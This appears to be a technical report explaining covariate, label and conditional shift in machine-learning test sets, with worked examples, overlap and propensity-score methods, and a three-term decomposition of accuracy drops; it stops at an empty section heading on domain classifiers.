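# Covariate Shift, Conditional Shift and Label Shift in Out-of-Distribution Test Sets

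## What covariate shift, conditional shift and label shift are

In machine learning, an out-of-distribution test set is a set of labelled examples drawn from a different probability distribution than the training data. Researchers build such sets because models in use receive data unlike their training data, such as records of patients at another hospital or spam from a later year. Standard supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. When this assumption is false, accuracy tends to fall, by amounts that vary widely. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled fifteen prediction tasks, each with a test population that differs from the training population in a known respect. A tuned baseline model's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points on the answers of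 students at schools not in the training data, but by little more than one point on incomes in a region not in the training data.

Neither number shows what caused it, and the possible causes require different fixes. The new schools may have had kinds of students who were rare in the training data (covariate shift). Students with the same record of past answers may have had a different chance of answering correctly there (conditional shift). Or correct answers may have been less common overall (label shift).

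### Domains and two ways to factor a distribution

A domain is a source of labelled data with its own joint distribution P(X,Y), where X stands for the inputs and Y for the label. In Camelyon17-WILDS, a collection of cell images that Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, use as their running example, each hospital is a domain, X is an image and Y records whether it shows a tumour. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and label, and one can always write it as a product in two ways:

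P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first factorization, P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how probable each label is given the input. In the second, P(Y) describes how often each label occurs, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs look like within each class. Both factorizations hold for every joint distribution, so either can be used as long as the distribution doesn't change.

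Covariate shift means that P(X) changes between the training and test domains while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Conditional shift means that P(Y|X) changes, whatever happens to the other factors.

The support of a distribution is the region of input space where it puts probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) precisely defines the support as the set of points whose every neighbourhood has probability above zero. The density ratio q(x)/p(x), with p for the training domain and q for the test domain, measures how much more likely an input is in the test domain. A ratio of 3 means the input occurs three times as often there. Outside the training support, the ratio has no finite value and the training data don't determine P(Y|X),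 so "P(Y|X) stayed the same" has no clear meaning for those inputs.

### A worked example

Let X be whether a person has a particular symptom (X=1) or not (X=0), and let Y be whether they are ill. The training data come from an ordinary month, when 10% of the people examined are ill, and the test data come from an epidemic, when 50% are. In both domains, the symptom appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. This is a pure label shift, because P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same.

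In the ordinary month, ill people with the symptom make up 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 of everyone, and healthy people with the symptom make up 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, so P(X=1) = 0.17 and P(ill|X=1) = 0.08/0.17 ≈ 0.47. In the epidemic, the two shares are 0.40 and 0.05, so P(X=1) = 0.45 and P(ill|X=1) = 0.40/0.45 ≈ 0.89. Among people without the symptom, the probability of illness rises from 0.02/0.83 ≈ 0.02 to 0.10/0.55 ≈ 0.18. An analyst who looked only at P(X) and P(Y|X) would find that both had changed, and could easily report that the patients and the meaning of the symptom had both changed.

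By Bayes' rule, the odds of illness for a person with a given input equal the odds in the whole population times the ratio P(x|ill)/P(x|healthy). Label shift doesn't change that ratio. Here it raises the population odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so the odds at every input grow by a factor of nine. They go from 8:9 to 8:1 with the symptom, and from 2:81 to 2:9 without it.

In the ordinary month, the most accurate classifier calls everyone healthy, because even someone with the symptom has a slightly less than one-half probability of being ill. This classifier is right 90% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in the epidemic. A classifier that calls people ill whenever they have the symptom is right 89% of the time in training and 85% of the time in the epidemic.

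Suppose instead that, with the same training data, X is a cause of the illness, such as exposure to a toxin. If exposure becomes more common while the risk at each level of exposure stays the same, that is a covariate shift. Now suppose instead that the people stay the same, but under a new diagnostic rule, half of those with X=1 who used to count as healthy count as ill. This is a conditional shift with P(X) fixed.

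| | Training | Label shift | Covariate shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(ill) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.145 |
| P(X=1) | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| P(X=1\|ill) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| P(X=1\|healthy) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| P(ill\|X=1) | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| P(ill\|X=0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In both the label-shift and covariate-shift columns, 45% of people have X=1. The two cases therefore look identical without labels from the test domain, although half the people are ill in one and fewer than a quarter in the other. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes the same problem with a pneumonia detector. The detector was trained on X-rays from August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and it flags 5% of patients in January. The detector has not changed, so P(X)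 must have. The true rate could be 5% or something higher, depending on what else one assumes, and it cannot be determined without any assumption.

The type of a shift is therefore a claim about which factor stayed fixed. The discovery that P(X) moved, or that P(Y|X) moved, does not establish it. The claim also depends on what the analyst counts as an input. If the medical record had a field for "epidemic under way", the probability of illness given the symptom and that field could be the same in both domains, and the label shift would turn into a covariate shift. (It would be an awkward one, since the training data would contain no case with the field switched on.)

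The same change can be both a label shift and a covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) constructs a case with two classes whose inputs lie in separate intervals. When the class frequencies change, P(X) changes too, but P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) stay fixed, so both definitions are met. P(Y|X) stays fixed because each input already determines its label. The new class frequencies only multiply the odds of each label, which are already zero or infinite. The paper avoids the overlap by requiring that P(X|Y) change in covariate shift. Without that condition, the overlap is harmless. Where inputs nearly determine labels, as in clear photographs of everyday objects, a change in class frequencies will barely affect P(Y|X), but in diagnosis or credit scoring the effect can be large.

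### How causal direction supports the claim

The data alone often cannot show which factor stayed fixed, but knowledge of how the data arise may. Amos Storkey argues this in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Storkey reads each factorisation as a causal model. For example, let X be a person's recent smoking habits and Y be lung cancer in five years' time. Future cancer cannot cause present smoking, so P(X)P(Y|X) follows the causal order. A public smoking ban changes P(X) but not the risk for someone with given habits. Spam filters built on the naive Bayes model assume the reverse order, in which the kind of email determines its words. If the proportion of spam changes, P(X|Y) can stay fixed, but P(Y|X) must then change. Storkey warns that a model of P(Y|X) may do very well on this second kind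 of data while nothing changes, but that this is no evidence that it will do well after a shift.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, turned the intuition into a general principle, the independence of mechanism and input. They assume that the mechanism, P(effect|cause), contains no information about P(cause), so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. When a model predicts an effect from its cause ("causal" prediction), the mechanism is P(Y|X), and a change in the inputs should not change it. Their example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. The sequences and their statistics differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery is plausibly much the same. When a model predicts a cause from its effect ("anticausal" prediction), the mechanism is P(X|Y). Recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal because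 a writer first intends a 7 and then produces the image. Here P(Y|X) depends on both the mechanism and the label frequencies, so it changes whenever the frequencies change, as it did in the epidemic.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) goes furthest by including the causal direction in its definitions. Covariate shift can occur only in problems where the inputs X cause the labels Y, and label shift only where Y causes X. This removes the ambiguity of the separate intervals, but it means that nobody can name a shift before settling the direction of causation, which can be hard. The paper's standard example of X causing Y is credit card fraud, because it takes the user's behaviour to determine whether there is fraud. One could equally say that a stolen card causes the unusual purchases, in which case Y causes X.

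The causal direction between inputs and label can also vary within a field. Smoking causes disease, a cough is an effect of it, and a patient's record may contain both. *Semi-Generative Modelling*, a 2018 paper on inputs that mix causes and effects of the label, notes that covariate shift is a commonly used but untestable assumption that already has causal content. With a mixed record, a fall in smoking leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, but a new virus that raises everyone's risk of disease changes it. P(X|Y) may change in either case.

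The causal argument also has premises that can fail. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that cause and effect share no hidden common cause, and a mechanism and its input can change in the same year for unrelated reasons. Data collection can also break both factorisations. Storkey's chapter mentions handwriting collections from which someone has discarded the illegible characters. Some characters are illegible more often than others, so discarding them changes the label frequencies. It also changes what the remaining images of each character look like, so neither P(Y) nor P(X|Y) matches the unfiltered data, even though the direction of causation is clear. Gardner and colleagues think that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three types. If so, the pure types are best treated as idealisations, and it is more useful to ask how much of each type a test set contains.

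### The confusion of names

Terminology varies between papers, so readers need to check the formulas in each one. A change in P(Y|X), which this report calls conditional shift, is more often called "concept shift" or "concept drift", and Chen and Xia also call it "Y|X shift". Some authors also require a marginal distribution to stay fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed when X causes Y, and as a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed when Y causes X. Label shift is called "prior probability shift" in Storkey's chapter and "target shift", "prior shift" or "class-prior change" elsewhere, and González and colleagues list more variants.

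Two uses of these terms are misleading. The first is the use of "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y). *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) and work that follows it use the term this way, to mean that the inputs of each class look different while the label frequencies stay fixed. P(Y|X) often changes as well, but either conditional can change without the other. In the covariate-shift column of the table, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y|X) does not, while the label-shift column shows the reverse.

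The second concerns label shift, which *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) defines as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. But P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the inputs, so if P(Y) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed, the distribution of inputs must have changed, which is covariate shift. By this definition, the toxin example would count as label shift and the epidemic would not. Methods designed for label shift in the usual sense require P(X|Y) to be fixed, which it would not be in most cases that fit this definition.

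Authors often use these terms more loosely, which does less harm when they admit it. Gardner and colleagues name each shift only by which distribution changes, P(X), P(Y) or P(Y|X), and acknowledge in a footnote that this stretches the terms. Under their definitions, the epidemic is all three shifts at once.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate a harmful covariate shift with two bell curves, one for each class, centred at −1.5 and 1.5. In the test data, they move the second curve to 0.5. They state that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that the best boundary between the classes has moved. These claims contradict each other, because the best boundary lies where P(Y|X) crosses one half. If each curve still belongs to one class and the classes are of equal size, the crossing moves from 0 to −0.5, and the example is a conditional shift.

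### Why the type matters

The general way to adapt a model to a new domain is to refit it with each training example weighted by q(x,y)/p(x,y), the ratio of the example's probability in the test domain to its probability in the training domain. Computing this ratio requires labelled test data, but an assumption about the type of shift simplifies it. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) cancels and the weight becomes the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Under label shift, P(X|Y) cancels and the weight becomes q(y)/p(y), one number per class. Computing this weight requires the label frequencies of the test domain, which Lipton and colleagues estimate from a model's predictions. Every class in the test data must also occur in the training data.

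Researchers disagree about how much reweighting helps under covariate shift. The correct prediction at each input has not changed, so a sufficiently flexible model with enough data needs no correction. Storkey therefore regards the gain as computational. For example, a straight line that fits a curve badly overall can fit it well where the test inputs lie. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that with finite data a learner may favour simple functions that fit well only where training inputs are plentiful, so there is reason to adapt even when P(Y|X) is stable. Reweighting cannot add examples where the training data have few or none, so the remedy is to collect and label new inputs of that kind. For this reason, Taschin and colleagues treat covariate shift as a lack of data points.

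More data from the training domain will not correct a conditional shift such as the new diagnostic rule, because the additional examples would still carry labels from the old rule, which counts as healthy some of the people with X=1 whom the new rule counts as ill. Unlabelled test inputs are of little use either. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues argue that, except in special cases such as labels that flip at random, one can hardly correct for a change in P(Y|X) when X causes Y, because P(X) contains no information about the new relation. The remaining option is to obtain new labels under the new rule.

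Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make the training inputs match the test inputs yet barely improve predictions. In the epidemic, the label-shift weights are 5 for each ill person in the training data and 0.56 for each healthy one, and they bring P(ill|X=1) to its true value of 0.89. An analyst who mistook the epidemic for a covariate shift would instead weight people with the symptom by 2.65 and people without it by 0.66. The reweighted training data would then match the test inputs, with 45% of people showing the symptom. But only 22.5% would be ill, less than half the true share, and P(ill|X=1) would stay at 0.47, so calling everyone healthy would still appear to be the most accurate rule.

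## Why conditional distributions can be compared only where both domains have data

To establish a conditional shift, an analyst has to compare P(Y|X=x) in the training and test domains at the same input x. This was easy in the symptom and illness example because X took only two values and both domains had plenty of people with each. Out-of-distribution test sets often contain inputs that the training data lack, so the analyst can't make the comparison at those inputs.

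Suppose the training domain consists of photographs of cats and dogs, and the test domain consists of pencil sketches of them. One possible labelling rule gives every image the name of the animal it shows. Another labels photographs the same way but labels sketches of cats "dog" and sketches of dogs "cat". The rules agree on every photograph, so no number of labelled photographs can show which one the training domain follows. Labelled sketches can't show this either, because they come from the test domain and reveal only that domain's rule. Most people would guess that the training domain follows the first rule, but they would be relying on what they know about cats and annotators rather than on the photographs.

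### Why the average has no fixed value

Chen and Xia state the problem as a lemma. A function counts as the conditional probability of a label given the input X if, for every region of input space, summing the function over the region, with each input weighted by its probability, gives the probability that an input falls in the region and has the label.

An input in the test support but outside the training support has a neighbourhood Z with positive probability in the test domain and zero probability in the training domain. Replacing the training domain's function on Z with any constant c between 0 and 1 therefore leaves every total unchanged, so the new function is an equally valid version of the training domain's P(Y|X). But in an average over test inputs, Z contributes c times its test probability, so changing c from 0 to 1 raises the average by that probability.

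Chen and Xia call the resulting average arbitrary, which is too strong when the supports partly overlap. If 5% of test inputs lie where the training domain has no probability, the label probabilities assumed for those inputs can change the average by at most 5 percentage points. The average can take any value from 0 to 1 only if all test inputs lie there. Suppose a test set is 30% photographs and 70% sketches, the training domain has no sketches, and the two domains' label probabilities differ by 0.02 on every photograph. If the label has probability 1 for every sketch in the test domain, the average difference over the test set could be anything from 0.006 to 0.706.

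### What this does to an error bound

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound on the test error of any model for a task with two classes:

test error ≤ training error + d(P,Q) + min( E_P|f_P − f_Q| , E_Q|f_P − f_Q| )

The labelling functions f_P and f_Q give the probability of label 1 at each input in the training and test domains. The distance d(P,Q) depends only on the input distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any region where two candidate models differ by more than some threshold. The last term, the conditional one, is the smaller of two averages of the gap between f_P and f_Q, one over the training inputs and the other over the test inputs.

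The difficulty arises because the proof has to evaluate one domain's labelling function on the other domain's inputs. A model's test error is its average distance from f_Q over the test inputs. Averaging over the training inputs instead adds at most d(P,Q), and then replacing f_Q with f_P adds at most the average gap between the two functions over the training inputs. This order requires values of f_Q on training inputs, and the reverse order requires values of f_P on test inputs.

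In an example from the same paper, the conditional term can be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on how each domain's labelling function is defined where that domain has no data. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. The test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. Zhao and colleagues extend each formula to the whole line and find a term of 1/2. They also note that a single rule, label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, classifies both domains perfectly. If that rule is the labelling function in both domains, the term is 0. If the two labelling functions disagree wherever either domain has data, the term is 1. All three choices fit every example that either domain could produce.

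The theorem holds for each choice, as long as the labelling functions belong to the class that d(P,Q) covers, so one may use the choice that gives the smallest bound. (In this example the bound is useless whatever the choice. Interval rules can separate the two sets of inputs completely, so d(P,Q) is 1, and no error rate exceeds 1.) But the last term can't measure conditional shift, because its value depends on the labels someone chose for inputs where a domain has no data. Chen and Xia add that nobody can estimate this term from samples when the supports differ. They instead compare labels at nearby inputs, which they pair by optimal transport.

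### Common support is not enough

Where the supports overlap, both conditional distributions are defined, but there may still be too little data to compare them. For example, two normal input distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 10 have identical supports, because both densities are positive everywhere. But the chance that an example falls closer to the other domain's mean than to its own is about 3 in 10 million. With a million examples from each domain, an analyst would probably find no input in one that resembled any input in the other.

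Overlap is the degree to which both domains give substantial probability to the same inputs. Most of the theory comes from causal inference, where researchers compare treated and untreated people with the same characteristics (covariates). Their main tool is the propensity score e(x), the probability that a person with covariates x received the treatment. For two domains with equally many examples, the counterpart is the probability that an example with input x came from the training domain, e(x) = p(x)/(p(x)+q(x)).

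D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) distinguish two requirements in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Population overlap requires e(x) to be strictly between 0 and 1, while strict overlap requires it to stay between η and 1−η for some fixed η above zero. With η = 0.1 and equal sample sizes, strict overlap means that no input is more than nine times as likely in one domain as in the other. Two different normal distributions do not satisfy strict overlap for any η, because their density ratio becomes arbitrarily large or close to zero in the tails.

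Poor overlap can ruin an estimate even in a large dataset. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the effect of 401(k) retirement plans on American savings. A standard estimator implied that taking part in a plan lowered people's net financial assets by $13,042. This result was due to two people with extreme scores, who had weights of about 31 and 98. The paper's corrected estimator gave a gain of $8,864.

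### Why overlap weakens as inputs gain dimensions

Each additional input variable can add a little evidence about which domain an example came from. Suppose the inputs are independent yes/no features, each "yes" for 60% of training examples and 40% of test examples. The two domains overlap very well on any single feature. The table shows how the overlap changes as features are added. Its second column gives the accuracy of the best possible domain classifier, a model that predicts which domain an example came from. The third gives the share of examples whose propensity score lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

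| Number of features | Best domain classifier | Examples with score in [0.1, 0.9] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 68% | 100% |
| 25 | 85% | 56% |
| 101 | 98% | 7% |

D'Amour and colleagues prove general versions of this. Strict overlap limits the total information that the inputs can hold about the domain, and the limit is the same for any number of inputs. The average amount that each input adds to the others must therefore shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The average difference in means between the domains must shrink too, unless the inputs are strongly correlated. With η = 0.1, equal sample sizes and 10,000 independent inputs, their bound allows an average difference of at most 0.027 standard deviations, and few pairs of real domains are that similar.

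They also show that under strict overlap a domain classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 1−η. If a classifier's true accuracy is 98%, then η can be at most 0.02, and at most (1−0.98)/0.1, or 20%, of examples can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. This bound is loose, since the share in the table is 7%, but calculating it requires only the classifier's accuracy.

High dimension doesn't always destroy overlap. If a few underlying factors account for most of the variation in the inputs, as may be true of images with highly correlated pixels, the bound on the means need not shrink. If the domain depends on the inputs only through a short summary of them, overlap in the summary is enough. For example, if two hospitals differ only in the ages of their patients, adding a hundred other fields to the records doesn't reduce the overlap, provided that patients of the same age have the same distribution of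 those fields at both hospitals.

Adding inputs also has a benefit. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that in observational studies, more covariates make it more plausible that the groups are comparable after adjustment, but less plausible that they overlap. Adding the field for "epidemic under way" is an extreme case, because the domains then share no values of X and nobody can check whether P(Y|X) is the same in both.

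### Trimming and overlap weighting

Causal researchers often respond to poor overlap by dropping people who have no good comparison. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) worked out which people to drop to make the estimate as precise as possible. When outcomes are equally variable everywhere, they drop everyone with a propensity score outside an interval [α, 1−α], and [0.1, 0.9] is close to the best choice for a wide range of distributions. In a well-known job training dataset, their method dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people, which by their calculation reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000 relative to an estimate for everyone. Most of the untreated people were so unlike the trainees that an average effect for the whole sample was essentially impossible to estimate.

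After trimming, the estimate concerns only the remaining 312 people. Crump and colleagues acknowledge this change in their title, and Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that the remaining people may not represent the population that policymakers care about. Treating the trimmed estimate as an answer to the original question can be badly misleading. Ma and colleagues ran a simulation with a true effect of zero, using a standard estimator with an incorrect outcome model. After trimming at 0.10, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 34% of the time. They restore the original target by fitting a polynomial near the edge and using it to reconstruct the contribution of the dropped people, which works if outcomes vary smoothly there.

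A cutoff also treats a person with a score of 0.101 very differently from one with 0.099. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, object that results can be sensitive to the cutoff and that there is little theory to guide the choice. Their overlap weights equal each person's probability of having been in the other group, which is 1−e(x) for treated people and e(x) for untreated people. The weights never exceed 1, and after weighting, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, no other weighting that balances the groups gives an estimate with lower variance in large samples. Li and colleagues also use the method for descriptive comparisons between groups that no one could assign people to, such as medical spending by people of different races. A comparison of two domains is also descriptive.

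### Three shared distributions

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, carry these ideas over to machine learning. They compare a model's conditional risk, its expected loss at a given input under one domain's labels, between the training and test domains. Since each risk is defined only on its own domain's support, they average both over a shared distribution, an artificial distribution of inputs that is concentrated where both domains have data. This average becomes the conditional part of their decomposition of an accuracy drop. They give three possible densities:

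- s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x)+q(x))
- s(x) ∝ min(p(x), q(x))
- s(x) ∝ p(x)+q(x) where the smaller density is at least ε times the larger, and 0 elsewhere

With equal sample sizes, overlap weighting, a weighting that imitates pair matching, and trimming produce these populations. For example, overlap weighting multiplies the pooled density (p+q)/2 by e(1−e), where e is the propensity score, which gives pq/(p+q) up to a constant. Trimming to propensity scores in [0.1, 0.9] corresponds to ε = 1/9.

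Suppose for simplicity that the input has only three possible values: photograph, painting and sketch. Their frequencies are P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in training and Q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) in testing. For the first density, pq/(p+q) is 0.06/0.7 = 0.086 for photographs, 0.09/0.6 = 0.15 for paintings and 0.086 for sketches. Dividing by their sum, 0.321, gives (0.27, 0.47, 0.27). For the second, min(p, q) is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing by the sum gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

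The third depends on ε. The ratio of the smaller frequency to the larger is 1/6 for photographs and sketches and 1 for paintings. Any ε up to 1/6 keeps all three, and p+q = (0.7, 0.6, 0.7) normalizes to (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). Any larger ε leaves only paintings.

Suppose the model's error rate on sketches is 30 percentage points higher under the test domain's labels than under the training domain's, with no difference for photographs or paintings. The last column shows the variance from Li and colleagues' formula, assuming equal sample sizes and equally variable losses, scaled so that the lowest value is 1.

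| Average taken over | Photographs | Paintings | Sketches | Average gap (points) | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.58 |
| Test inputs | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 18.0 | 1.58 |
| pq/(p+q) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| min(p,q) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 1.07 |
| p+q, ε = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 10.5 | 1.11 |
| p+q, ε = 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 2.14 |

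The first two shared distributions are similar. Where one domain's density is much larger than the other's, pq/(p+q) nearly equals the minimum, and where the densities are equal it is half the minimum, so it puts relatively less weight on the paintings. The version with a cutoff is easy to explain because it pools the comparable examples, but here a small change in ε moves the measured gap from 10.5 points to zero. Cai and colleagues prefer pq/(p+q) partly because the choice of ε is arbitrary. They report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to which of the three they used. That may well hold for many datasets, but the table shows that it can fail when the conditional shift is concentrated where overlap is poor.

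The sum of the minima before rescaling shows how much the domains overlap, which the shared distribution can't show because it always sums to 1. Here the minima sum to 0.5, so half of each domain's probability has a counterpart in the other. If the sum were 0.01, the same procedure would still return an average gap, but that gap would describe only 1% of each domain's probability. If the sum were 0, there would be no shared distribution.

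### Why no general test exists for continuous inputs

In the example with three kinds of images, an analyst can compare the labels within each kind. This is harder for continuous inputs, such as blood pressure or the brightness of a pixel, even when overlap is excellent. Each exact value has probability zero, so the training and test sets will almost never share an input, and any comparison has to use the labels of nearby inputs.

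The hypothesis that P(Y|X) is the same in both domains means that the label is independent of the domain given the input. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved a limit on tests of this hypothesis. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for all distributions, its chance of detecting a real difference is also at most 5%, whatever the difference and the sample size. Such a test is no better at detecting differences than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

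Intuitively, a single labelling rule can oscillate as finely as one likes. Suppose every training example has label 0 and every test example has label 1, with their inputs thoroughly mixed. One extremely jagged rule, shared by both domains, could have produced these labels, even though they look like an obvious conditional shift. A test that must never mistake a jagged rule for a shift therefore can't report a shift here. Restricting all variables to a bounded range doesn't help. The problem also isn't limited to tiny differences, since Shah and Peters show that some undetectable alternatives are at least a fixed distance from every distribution that satisfies the hypothesis.

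The result doesn't apply when the inputs take only a few values, as in the example with the three kinds of images. It also doesn't apply when comparing P(X) alone, where shuffling the domain names among the examples gives a valid test. Conditional independence becomes testable too if the probability of each domain given the input is known exactly, as it would be if a benchmark designer had assigned examples to domains by a known random rule.

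Otherwise the analyst has to rule out some labelling functions in advance. Shah and Peters propose predicting the label and the domain separately from the inputs, then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Their test is valid if the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors, measured against the true conditional averages, shrinks faster than one over the sample size. This is a fairly mild form of smoothness assumption.

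For labels 0 and 1, the covariance at input x equals e(x)(1−e(x)) times the difference between the two domains' label probabilities. With equal sample sizes, the test measures the average of this difference over the shared distribution pq/(p+q), up to a constant. The test does not detect a shift in which differences at different inputs have opposite signs and cancel.

### What one can say outside common support

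Where only the test domain has data, labelled test examples still show how often the model is wrong, for example that it misclassifies 40% of the sketches. They can't show whether it would have done better on the same sketches under the training domain's labels, so an analyst can't tell how much of the error comes from a changed relation between inputs and labels and how much from unfamiliar inputs. Without assumptions about those unobserved labels, the analyst can only report a range like the one from 0.006 to 0.706.

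Smoothness is the most common assumption. If the probability of a label changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, then its value at distance r from a training input is known to within Lr. With L = 0.5, the probability is known to within 0.1 at a distance of 0.2, but at a distance of 2 the margin is 1, which gives no information. Chen and Xia make a similar assumption to prove that their estimate of conditional shift converges. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of patients with severe sepsis, uses a related condition called "interpolation overlap". It requires every treated patient to lie within the region that the untreated patients enclose, and vice versa, so that estimates only fill gaps between observations. This is also hard to achieve with many covariates. A sketch is far from any photograph in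 pixel space, so assuming smoothness there does little to determine the label probabilities for the sketches of cats and dogs.

Assuming that only some aspects of the input matter may help more. D'Amour and colleagues describe a version of this assumption from causal inference, in which the outcome depends on the covariates only through a summary score, so the groups need to overlap only in that score. If an image's label depends only on the animal's shape, then a sketch and a photograph of the same shape are comparable even if their pixels are very different. D'Amour and colleagues also consider an effect that is the same for everyone, which one can measure where overlap is good and apply elsewhere. For domains, this would mean that the label gap is the same size at every input. This assumption would be hard to defend in the earlier example, where the new diagnostic rule changed the labels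 only of people with X=1.

A fixed causal mechanism is a stronger assumption. If the machinery that splices genetic sequences is the same in two species, as Schölkopf and colleagues suppose, then the two labelling functions are equal everywhere, and labelled sequences from the second species also show how the first would splice them. This reasoning assumes there is no conditional shift, so it can't be evidence that there is none. Data from the region where both domains have support can contradict the assumption, but even if the labelling functions agree there, they may differ elsewhere.

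When people assign labels by following written instructions, a test set's designer can sometimes make the missing comparison by giving the sketches to the annotators who labelled the photographs, or by applying the new diagnostic rule to the old records. This provides labels under both rules for the same inputs, which closes the range without any assumption about distance or shape. This is not possible when the label is an event in the world. If a hospital never treated a certain kind of patient, nobody can observe how those patients would have fared there.

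## Dividing a drop in accuracy among the shifts

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 85% on held-out training data to 66% on an out-of-distribution test set. Its developers will want to know how much of the 19-point drop comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition"), uses the shared distribution to split such a drop into three terms that add up to it exactly.

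### Three terms

Let R_P(x) be the model's conditional risk at input x under the training domain's labels, and R_Q(x) its conditional risk under the test domain's labels. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, these are error rates at x. The model's training loss is the average of R_P over the training inputs, E_P[R_P], and its test loss is the average of R_Q over the test inputs, E_Q[R_Q]. Both the inputs and the risks differ between these averages. DISDE gets from one to the other in three steps, by way of the shared distribution S, and changes only the inputs or only the risks at each step:

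- familiar-input term: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- conditional term: E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]
- new-input term: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

The intermediate averages cancel in the sum, which leaves the test loss minus the training loss.

The table returns to the example of photographs, paintings and sketches, with a new set of error rates.

| | Photographs | Paintings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frequency, p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
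| Test frequency, q | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Shared distribution, s | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Risk under training labels, R_P | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Risk under test labels, R_Q | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The training loss is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the test loss is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.34. Over the shared distribution, the average risk is 0.20 under the training labels and 0.273 under the test labels. The familiar-input term is therefore 0.05, the conditional term 0.073, and the new-input term 0.067. Changes in the inputs account for about 61% of the rise in loss, and the conditional shift accounts for the other 39%.

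### What each term suggests doing

A large familiar-input term means the model does worse on inputs common to both domains than on typical training inputs. The training data already contain such inputs, so if P(Y|X) is stable, refitting the model with more weight on them may be enough.

A large conditional term means that the model does worse on the same inputs when they are labelled as in the test domain. Cai and colleagues suggest labelling enough test-domain data to train a new model, or looking for additional input variables that make the relation between inputs and labels stable across domains.

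A large new-input term means the model does badly on inputs that are much more common in the test domain than in training. The remedy is to collect and label more of these inputs, for example by surveying demographic groups missing from the training data.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two input terms is partly arbitrary. In the example, the share of sketches rises from 0.10 to 0.27 in the first step and from 0.27 to 0.60 in the last, so sketches contribute to both terms. The familiar-input term also uses the training labels, while the new-input term uses the test labels. It is often safer to add the two terms together and to choose between reweighting and new data by checking how many relevant examples the training set has.

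### Estimating the terms with a domain classifier

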